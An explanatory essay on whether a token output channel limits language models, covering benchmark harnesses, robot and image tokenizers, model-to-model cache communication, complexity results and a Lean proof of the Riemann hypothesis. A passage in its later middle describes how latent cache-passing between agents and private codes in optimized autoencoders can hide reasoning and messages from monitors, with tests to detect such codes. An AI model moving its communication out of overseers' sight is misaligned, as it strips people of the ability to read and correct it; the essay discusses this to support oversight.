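The same list puts GPT-5.6's 7.8% in one column with GPT-6.2's 100%, although the first score comes from the standard harness. This makes the progress between July and November look larger than it was. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, makes the opposite mistake by attributing the whole gain to the harness. With retained reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol still scored only 38.3%. That was on the public games, which are somewhat harder, but the difference between 38.3%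 and 100% is too large for the harness alone to explain.

ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use, provided developers report them and the cost. He rejects harnesses built for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. A custom harness can make a large difference on games it suits and none on others. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another game the model scored 0% with or without it.

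Some harnesses also add new actions. In a separate test called PRO-LONG, ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run code between moves. For a maze with guards, the model wrote one program to find a path, another for combat and a third to predict the patrols. It checked the programs' predictions against the game. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of a model and its tools, because the human players had no code interpreter or notepad.

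Open models can do well when they can run code or keep notes in files. ARC Prize awarded its first milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3 to a small model from Tufa Labs that plays by writing and running Python. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. It used a compressed open model with 176 billion parameters on a single graphics processor and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, without training on the test games. Frieder credits the result to the combination of the files, the compression, improvements to the software that runs the model, and reinforcement learning for one of the selected entries, so it doesn't measure the effect of the files alone.

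### Robot actions

Every action described so far began as text. A robot arm needs numbers, such as joint angles, many times a second, and a network can produce these either as tokens or directly.

The simplest way to represent a robot's movements as tokens is to divide each joint's range into 256 steps and give every step its own token. For a joint that turns 180 degrees, one step is about 0.7 degrees. A robot with 14 joints and 50 commands a second needs 14 × 50 = 700 tokens for each second of movement. Most of these tokens are nearly redundant, because a joint hardly moves in a fiftieth of a second. A model can therefore score well in training by repeating the previous position while learning very little about the task.

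Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025) developed a better tokenizer, *FAST*. It expresses the curve of each joint's movement over one second as a sum of slow and fast waves, as JPEG does with images. It then rounds the strength of each wave, which turns most of the fast ones to 0, and applies byte-pair encoding to the rest. For folding a shirt, this reduced 700 tokens to about 53.

The alternative is a continuous output, as in the robot model π0 from the company Physical Intelligence. A language model processes the camera images and the instruction. A smaller network attached to it, the action expert, starts with random numbers for the next 50 commands, a, and adjusts them in about ten steps:

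a ← a + δ · v(a, c)

Here c is the language model's internal results, v is the direction of change that the action expert has learned, and δ is the step size. The commands leave the network as ordinary decimal numbers, without passing through a vocabulary. Developers have to train both this output and action tokens on recorded robot movements, because a text model hasn't been trained to relate its hidden states to joint angles.

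When Pertsch and colleagues compared the two methods, the version of π0 that used FAST performed about as well as the continuous version with as little as a fifth of the training. But it took about 750 milliseconds to plan one second of movement, compared with 100 for the continuous version, mainly because the large language model had to produce the tokens one by one. A later model, π0.5, first learns from action tokens and then uses a continuous output when it runs. Neither method let these robots do a clearly wider range of tasks.

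Changing the output also doesn't ensure that a robot uses everything in its input. Xie and Alanwar trained a robot model in scenes where only the spoken or written instruction identified the task, and it completed the right task 97% of the time. In other scenes, the layout of the objects had always indicated the task during training. When they changed the instruction in those scenes, the robot did what the layout suggested and never followed the new instruction. A single model trained on both kinds of scene scored 98% in the first kind and 0% in the second. π0.5 followed the changed instructions in 28% of attempts but completed neither task in 42%. These robots ignored the instruction because their training data had made it unnecessary, and a wider output would not have fixed that.

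### Images and sound

A picture contains far more detail than a normal description. Xie and Alanwar compare the word "car", which takes a few bytes, with a photograph of one, which takes a few hundred thousand. They also mention a parlor game in which one player describes a picture and another tries to draw it. The drawing is usually close enough for a third player to guess the subject, but it is never identical to the original.

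Text can specify a picture exactly, because an image file is a sequence of bytes. At 17.6 bits per token, a file of 300,000 bytes would take at least 136,000 tokens. Writing out a photograph this way would be extremely slow, and ordinary language models haven't learned to do it. They can also write programs that draw simple shapes.

Developers therefore train networks with outputs made for images. In Meta's *Chameleon* (2024), a separate network divides a 512 × 512 pixel picture into 1,024 pieces and replaces each with one of 8,192 possible image tokens. The language model learns to predict these tokens along with words, and a decoder turns them back into pixels. Each token carries at most 13 bits, so the whole picture carries at most 13,312 bits, or about 1.7 kilobytes, and the decoder has to fill in much of the fine detail.

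*Transfusion* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) represents text as tokens and images as continuous vectors. To generate an image, it starts with random vectors and gradually removes the noise, much as π0 does with its commands. In tests with similar models and data, it matched the image quality of Chameleon's method with less than a third of the training compute. This is good evidence that turning images into tokens can waste compute, but much weaker evidence that text models could already produce images if text tokens didn't limit them, because both systems learned to produce images by training on large collections of them.

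An intermediate solution sends a caption to a separate image generator, sometimes with a little extra data. According to Xie and Alanwar, such systems can compress a picture to a few thousandths of a bit per pixel. At 0.003 bits per pixel, a million-pixel picture takes 3,000 bits, which would fit into about 170 text tokens. The result resembles the original because the generator has already learned what cars and streets look like. The generator can't reproduce details that are missing from both the caption and the extra data.

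Sound works similarly. Moshi, a speech model that the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, describes audio with eight tokens at a time, 12.5 times a second. Each comes from a list of 2,048, so it carries 11 bits:

12.5 · 8 · 11 = 1,100 bits per second

Xie and Alanwar cite a measurement, across 17 languages, that human speech carries about 39 bits of linguistic information per second. Most of Moshi's channel is therefore available for what a transcript leaves out, such as the speaker's voice, tone and timing. Moshi gains this capacity over text even though its output still consists of tokens from a fixed list. An ordinary chatbot's voice is limited because the chatbot has only word tokens, and developers can remove that limit by adding tokens for sound and training on recordings.

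### Messages between models without text

A demonstration that circulated online in early 2025 showed two AI agents speaking English on the phone, then switching to modem-like sounds when they discovered that both were machines. Xie and Alanwar consider this reasonable, since language suits the pace of human listeners and machines have no such limit. But the sounds encoded written messages, so the agents were still exchanging tokens.

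Fu, Min and colleagues went further in *Cache-to-Cache* (2025), which connects two language models through their key-value caches. Both models read the same question. A trained component, the fuser, then combines the first model's cached keys and values, K₁ and V₁, with those of the second. In simplified form, the keys become:

K₂′ = K₂ + g · F(K₁, K₂)

F is a small network, and g is a learned switch that turns the connection on or off for each layer. The values change in the same way. The second model then writes the answer as usual. Fu and colleagues froze both models and trained only the fuser, which learned to make the second model predict good answers.

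Across their tests, this was about 3 to 5 percentage points more accurate than having the first model write a text message for the second, and about twice as fast because the first model didn't have to write anything. The gain in accuracy is harder to interpret, because the fuser had been trained to help the second model and the text channel had not. Small models may also write poor explanations. A fairer comparison would train the first model to write the most helpful message it can.

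A cache is much larger than the text it is computed from. In the 60-layer model from the earlier example, the cache for 1,000 tokens takes up 246 megabytes, while the text takes about 2 kilobytes. If both agents are copies of the same model, the receiver can usually compute the same cache by reading the text, in which case sending the cache saves time but adds no information.

This no longer holds if the sender's reasoning was never in text. In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), agents built from the same model reason by feeding hidden states back into the network, then pass on their caches, which include these unwritten steps. The method needs no further training. The paper reports up to 14.6% higher accuracy than single models or agents that communicate in text, and answers about four times as fast because the agents wrote 71–84% fewer tokens. The best-case accuracy gain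 combines the effects of reasoning in hidden states and sharing caches.

Such messages make a group of agents harder to monitor. Redwood Research includes states that pass between agents when it measures opaque serial depth. The depth of a group that communicates in text is no greater than that of one pass through a model, but it can be ten times as great if ten agents pass caches along in turn.

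Redwood's measure can miss a model's switch from text messages to vectors. If the model already reasons through many latent steps, the switch may add little to the longest chain, even though people can then read neither the reasoning nor the messages. Redwood therefore proposes a separate measure for that case.

### Reading hidden states from outside

People can also take information out of a network without the model choosing to send it. The simplest tool is a probe. To answer a yes-or-no question, a linear probe calculates:

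p = σ(w · h + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ again gives a number between 0 and 1. Software can act on the result directly, for example by stopping an agent when a probe indicates that the agent is about to delete the wrong files. The language model needs no further training, and the probe can produce its result before the model writes a token.

A probe's output bypasses the vocabulary, but its scope is narrow. Researchers have to choose in advance what each probe will predict, and they need enough labeled examples to train it. For example, a probe trained to predict how many legs an animal has won't also predict the animal's color.

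Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic researchers introduced in May 2026, are meant to give more open-ended descriptions. An autoencoder compresses something into a shorter form and then tries to reconstruct it. Here, the shorter form is text. One network receives a hidden state, h, and writes a description of it. Another reads only the description and produces an estimate of the original, ĥ. Training reduces the difference between them:

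loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²

A description of a hidden state counts as good if the state can be accurately reconstructed from it, so nobody has to label what each state means. This can reveal a plan or a suspicion that no one thought to look for.

The method also weakens the claim that hidden states are too rich for words, because it describes them in words. Some detail is inevitably lost, since a 100-token description carries at most 1,760 bits, far too few to reproduce the thousands of numbers in a hidden state exactly. But if a short text allows a good reconstruction, ordinary words can express much of what distinguishes one hidden state from another. The original model may just never have learned to describe its own states.

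A description can allow an accurate reconstruction of the hidden state without meaning what it appears to mean. Strong optimization could lead the two networks to use a private code, in which an innocent phrase stands for something unrelated. For this reason, Redwood doesn't count text from a strongly optimized autoencoder as readable when it measures opaque depth. Researchers can test for such a code by rewording a description and checking whether the reconstruction stays accurate. They can also change the hidden state to match a different description and see whether the model's behavior changes to fit it.

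## Whether a narrow channel limits what can be done

If a short description can stand in for a hidden state, text might be able to carry anything a model needs to pass on, as long as the model writes enough of it. In one sense this is certainly true. A vocabulary of V tokens allows Vⁿ different sequences of n tokens, so picking out one of M possible messages takes:

n = log M / log V, rounded up

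The hidden state in the earlier example takes up 131,072 bits, so about 7,440 tokens from gpt-oss-120b's vocabulary are enough to write it out exactly. But an ordinary model can't produce that sequence, because it has never learned to write its hidden states this way or to read them back.

That problem is different from one that no training could solve, and also from one that only makes a task slow. A limit can therefore mean that a task is:

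- **impossible:** no weights would let a model do it through this interface, however much the model writes;
- **not learned in practice:** suitable weights exist, but training doesn't find them;
- **more expensive:** the model can do it, but needs more tokens, time or money than it would with a wider channel.

### What written steps add

Suppose a language model reads a list of swaps in a shell game with five cups and has to say where the ball ends up. A transformer that answers immediately has to combine all the swaps in a fixed number of layers. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no choice of weights lets it do this for lists of every length.

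Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that writing removes this limit. The transformer notes the ball's position after every swap, and each new note takes three operations:

1. The network gets the ball's current position from its newest input token, which is the last note it wrote.
2. Attention finds the next swap in the list.
3. The multi-layer perceptron works out the new position from the two.

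The second operation is the hardest, because the model has to match the number of notes it has written to a place in the list. Merrill and Sabharwal represent a number x as a vector of length 1:

φ(x) = (x, 1, −x, −1) / √(2x² + 2)

Multiplying two such vectors entry by entry and adding up the products gives exactly 1 if the numbers are equal, and less than 1 if they aren't. For 3 and 4, the result is 0.997. For 300 and 301, it differs from 1 by 0.00000000006, which is too small a difference for 16-bit numbers to represent, so a real model would need another way to track its position in a long list.

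The table shows how the number of written steps changes what a transformer can solve. Some of the boundaries depend on unproven but widely accepted conjectures.

| Steps for an input of length n | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | A small class that excludes the shell game |
| About log n | Slightly more at best, but not whether one-way streets connect two places |
| About n | Everything a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including the shell game |
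| About n² | Also the one-way streets |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the class P, which an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

A model that passed on vectors of similar precision instead of tokens would have the same ceiling at P, because an ordinary computer can simulate each pass through the network in polynomial time.

The proofs assume idealized attention, which divides its weight equally among the selected positions and gives the others none. They also assume a modified form of normalization and numbers whose precision grows slowly with the length of the text. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a related result that needs only finite precision. According to that paper, the result shows that written steps let a network with a fixed number of layers solve serial problems that would otherwise need more layers as they got longer. These results don't guarantee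 that training will find the necessary weights, as Merrill and Sabharwal point out. They add that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical.

### Running any program

With unlimited text, a model can solve problems outside P. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) showed that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro can simulate a universal Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that can run any program. The text serves as the machine's memory. The model reads the symbols at the front and writes one or two new ones at the end. The window then moves forward by one symbol, so everything in memory eventually reaches the front.

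This machine needs 2,027 rules. The researchers found a single prompt that made Gemini apply every rule correctly when it always chose the most probable token. The rules cover every situation that can arise, so checking them was enough. A 2023 result had relied on outside software to interpret the model's output, so it was unclear how much of the computing the model itself did.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) points out that real context windows have a fixed size. A model that can use only its window will eventually stop or repeat itself. But a laptop's memory is finite too, and a window of a million tokens from gpt-oss-120b's vocabulary can hold about 10⁵³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ different texts.

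A more serious weakness is that someone other than the model has to supply the program. A printed table of the 2,027 rules would be just as universal as Gemini, though it contains no other knowledge. The theorem shows that tokens don't make any computation impossible, but it isn't evidence that a model can work out which computation would solve a problem.

Errors also matter more in practice than in the proof. If a model gets each step right with probability 1 − ε, the chance that it gets n steps right in a row is:

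(1 − ε)ⁿ

A calculation of a million steps succeeds 37% of the time if the error rate is one per million steps, and almost never if it is one per 10,000.

Written reasoning that simulates a program on a Turing machine can need about t² tokens for t steps of the program, because the machine has to move through its memory one cell at a time. In *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, Li, Svete and colleagues (2026) found a way to simulate the program with about t · w² tokens, where w is the number of bits in a memory address. They also showed that written reasoning needs at least about t · w tokens, because longer numbers take more tokens to write out.

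For a program with a million steps, w is about 20. Ignoring constant factors, the new method takes 400 million tokens instead of a trillion. A model that writes 100 tokens a second would need 46 days, while a laptop would run the program in a fraction of a second. A model with a code tool can skip nearly all of these tokens by writing the program and letting a computer run it.

Li and colleagues also analyzed a model that passes on vectors instead of tokens, and found about the same overhead. The one advantage of vectors in these proofs is that the model's hidden states can stay at a fixed width as the task grows. A model that writes tokens needs wider hidden states for larger tasks, unless it has an added recurrent layer.

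### How much people get through

People also communicate through a narrow channel. Speech carries about 39 bits per second, according to a 2019 study by Coupé and colleagues. A language model that writes 100 tokens a second, at about 4 bits each, produces about ten times as much.

Conveying something through a slower channel mostly just takes longer. *Information encoding and transmission profiles of first-language (L1) and second-language (L2) speech* compared recordings of the same texts by native and second-language speakers of English, French and Spanish. It reports that the second-language speakers produced fewer syllables per second and used more syllables per text. Their information rate was substantially lower, but they conveyed the same text.

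Zheng and Meister give an even lower figure for human behavior in general, about 10 bits per second. According to *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), they surveyed tasks involving typing, movement, perception and memory, and got about the same rate for all of them. A very fast typist, for example, presses about ten keys a second, and each letter carries only about one bit because the previous text makes it fairly predictable.

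Part of the gap between 39 and 10 bits per second comes from how much the listener can predict. The speech measurement uses only the preceding syllable as context. English spoken at 150 words a minute is about 15 characters a second. Even small language models reach 0.9 bits per character, and at that rate the speech carries only about 13 bits per second.

The lower figure can be criticized because it depends on which differences are counted. Pressing a key harder doesn't change a typed text, so the estimate ignores it, but on a piano it changes the music. A person who talks while walking constantly makes small corrections to stay upright, and none of them count as part of the conversation. The estimate is reasonable for the result of a chosen task, but it leaves out much of what the nervous system controls.

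The comparison with people has a larger weakness, because speech is a channel between minds, while a language model that reasons in writing uses tokens inside its own thinking. People built up science by exchanging words at these rates, which is good evidence that a narrow channel between minds is enough for very difficult work. But the brain doesn't have to turn its state into words after every moment of thought, so human speech is little evidence about the effect of a narrow channel inside thinking.

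### A proof in 17 million lines

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer normally does the checking because there are so many steps.

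The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly this statement, and that the proof is valid. Several independent programs checked the proof's validity, including two that come with their own proof that they can't accept an invalid proof.

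In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Rubinstein counts 175,187 files in the proof and finds that its main theorems depend on 1,484,729 declarations, such as definitions and intermediate results. Even at ten tokens a line, the text would fill 170 context windows of a million tokens, so no model could have had all of it in context at once.

Lean makes such a long text manageable in two ways. The model can use an earlier result by citing its statement, without keeping the proof in its context window. Lean also rejects any invalid step, so the model can try again before building on a mistake, and errors don't add up as they do in an unchecked calculation of a million steps.

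Alpöge also contributed a great deal. In his announcement, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says that he had the idea of combining two approaches from a simpler setting and guided Claude to the right analogous case. Claude then suggested decisive parts of the argument, including one that he expected to astonish other mathematicians. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report in Quanta that the work took months of repeated expert guidance. The proof is better evidence of what a model and an expert can do together through text than of what the model could have done alone.

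It may also favor a method that suits text well. Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching far more moves than a person could. So far, mathematicians have found no fundamentally new mathematics in it. If there is none, the proof is weaker evidence about discoveries that require new concepts, although Alpöge's account suggests that Claude did more than search.

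So far, the text has done much more to establish that the theorem is true than to explain why. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician known for his work with Lean, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge didn't publish a version in ordinary mathematical prose. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he first said this version ran to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that he had been joking and that the real figure was about 60,000.

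The argument didn't need to be that long. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a version with about 76,000 lines, over 200 times shorter. Rubinstein has written a 265-page draft for human readers with the help of several AI models, but it still relies on 13 hypotheses that it doesn't prove. A better-written text would help more here than a wider channel, since people would have to read the explanation either way.

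This success should carry over best to fields where a computer can check the result, as it can in much of programming. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". In drug development, a model can write down a promising molecule in one line, but testing it in patients takes years. A faster or wider output channel would hardly shorten the trial.

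### When the answer comes too late

Physical control is one of the strongest cases for a real limit, because a correct answer can be useless if it arrives late. Imagine a robot balancing a light pole with a weight at the top, one meter above its hand. Once the pole starts to fall, its lean grows roughly like this:

lean after t seconds = lean at the start · e^(t/τ), with τ = √(length / gravity) = 0.32 seconds

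The robot model π0 took about 100 milliseconds to plan its next second of movement with a continuous output, and about 750 with tokens. The lean grows by a factor of 1.4 in 100 milliseconds and by a factor of about 10 in 750, so with tokens, a lean of 1 degree becomes about 10 degrees before the robot starts to respond.

Whether the network can keep this pole upright depends on how long it takes to produce a token and how many tokens each command needs, not on the number of bits. By a standard result in control theory, the task requires a channel of only 1 / (τ · ln 2), or about 4.5 bits per second, if the corrections arrive in time, and one token a second could carry that much.

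The deadline can therefore make a task practically impossible for a given model and robot. Faster hardware or a more compact way of writing commands can make it possible again. A language model can also write a small control program in advance, which runs thousands of times a second without waiting for the model.

### Skills that resist description

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and called this tacit knowledge. One of his examples is riding a bicycle. A rider who begins to fall to one side steers toward that side, along a curve of radius r:

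r = v² / (g · tan θ)

Here v is the speed, g is gravity and θ is the angle of the lean. At 5 meters per second and 5 degrees, r is 29 meters. Cyclists follow this rule without knowing it. People who learn the formula still fall off because reading it doesn't train the body to apply it. The difficulty isn't a lack of bandwidth, since the formula is short enough for anyone to write down.

A 2023 article in The Hedgehog Review concludes that language models can't capture tacit or embodied knowledge, however large they become. This is a good argument about text, since nobody has written down most of what a carpenter's hands do. But it is weaker when applied to tokens in general, because the speech model Moshi learned tone and timing from recordings and still produces tokens from a fixed list.

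A person or a model can also use a skill without describing it. A chess master may be unable to explain why a move looks right, but specifying one of about 30 legal moves takes only 5 bits. Language models likewise write grammatical sentences without first stating the rules of grammar. The knowledge they use is in their weights, so the tokens only have to carry the result.

Tacit knowledge becomes a harder problem when a model has to learn on the job. If its weights are frozen, it can pass on what it learned today only as notes or other stored context. A good salesperson may be unable to explain how they sense that a customer is losing interest, and a model that picked up the same sense during a conversation might not be able to write it down either. This is the strongest case in which text and frozen weights together could limit a model, but nobody has measured how many valuable skills are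 this hard to describe.

### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long argued that language is too poor a basis for intelligence. In *AI and the limits of language* (2022), Browning and LeCun argue that a system trained only on words and sentences will never reach a human level of understanding, and that the problem is "the limited nature of language". In April 2026, LeCun told an audience at Brown University that systems that manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

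LeCun gives a more technical version of the argument in the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). A model can assign a probability to every possible next word because the vocabulary is finite. Nobody can do the same for every possible next frame of a video, and most of the details are unpredictable. LeCun therefore wants models to predict an abstract representation that leaves those details out. He compares this to using the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, to predict the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules.

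LeCun also thinks that intelligent systems have to reason by searching for solutions, and that this search "should not be performed in token space or language" but in a continuous representation. He considers generating many answers in text and picking the best a very primitive form of search.

His argument about video is a convincing criticism of predicting every pixel, but not of tokens in particular. A model that predicted every detail with continuous numbers would have the same trouble, and an abstract representation can be discrete, as with the ideal gas law, which fits into a few tokens. Language also leaves out unpredictable detail, which may be part of why predicting text has worked so well.

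The Riemann proof is strong evidence against the claim that language-based systems only seem smart, at least in mathematics. It also shows that reasoning can go very far when its results are written as text and software checks them. LeCun acknowledges in the interview that a system can check its own proofs and programs, so his view of search is more persuasive in areas without such a check. So far, though, models that reason in continuous vectors have done only modestly better than those that reason in text.

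LeCun also says that language models need training for every situation they may meet. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 makes this hard to defend as a general rule, though the games are simple and the model received them as text. His position is strongest on the physical world. Vision still causes most of the errors that leading models make on questions people find easy, and the robots that ignored their instructions had learned shortcuts from the scenes they trained on. These are mainly failures of perception and training, so replacing the output tokens would not be enough to fix them.

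### Which kind of limit each case is

| Case | Kind of limit | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Telling apart characters that the tokenizer merges | Impossible from the tokens alone | A different tokenizer, or a description in words |
| Following a rule that exists only in deleted text | Impossible | Keeping the original text |
| Solving shell games of any length without writing | Impossible, if the conjecture holds | Written or latent steps |
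| Balancing the pole with a delay of 750 milliseconds | Impossible in practice | A faster model or a separate controller |
| Writing out a hidden state exactly | Not learned, and expensive | Training, or passing on the vector itself |
| Riding a bicycle after reading about it | Not learned | Practice that changes the weights |
| Running a million program steps in writing | More expensive, with a growing risk of error | A tool that runs code |

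A task can move from one row to another when its conditions change. A shell game with five swaps is easy to solve without writing anything down, while one with a million swaps takes a lot of computation even with writing. A longer pole is easier to balance because it falls more slowly. With the weight nine meters up instead of one, τ is 0.96 seconds, and the lean grows by a factor of only 2.2 during a delay of 750 milliseconds.
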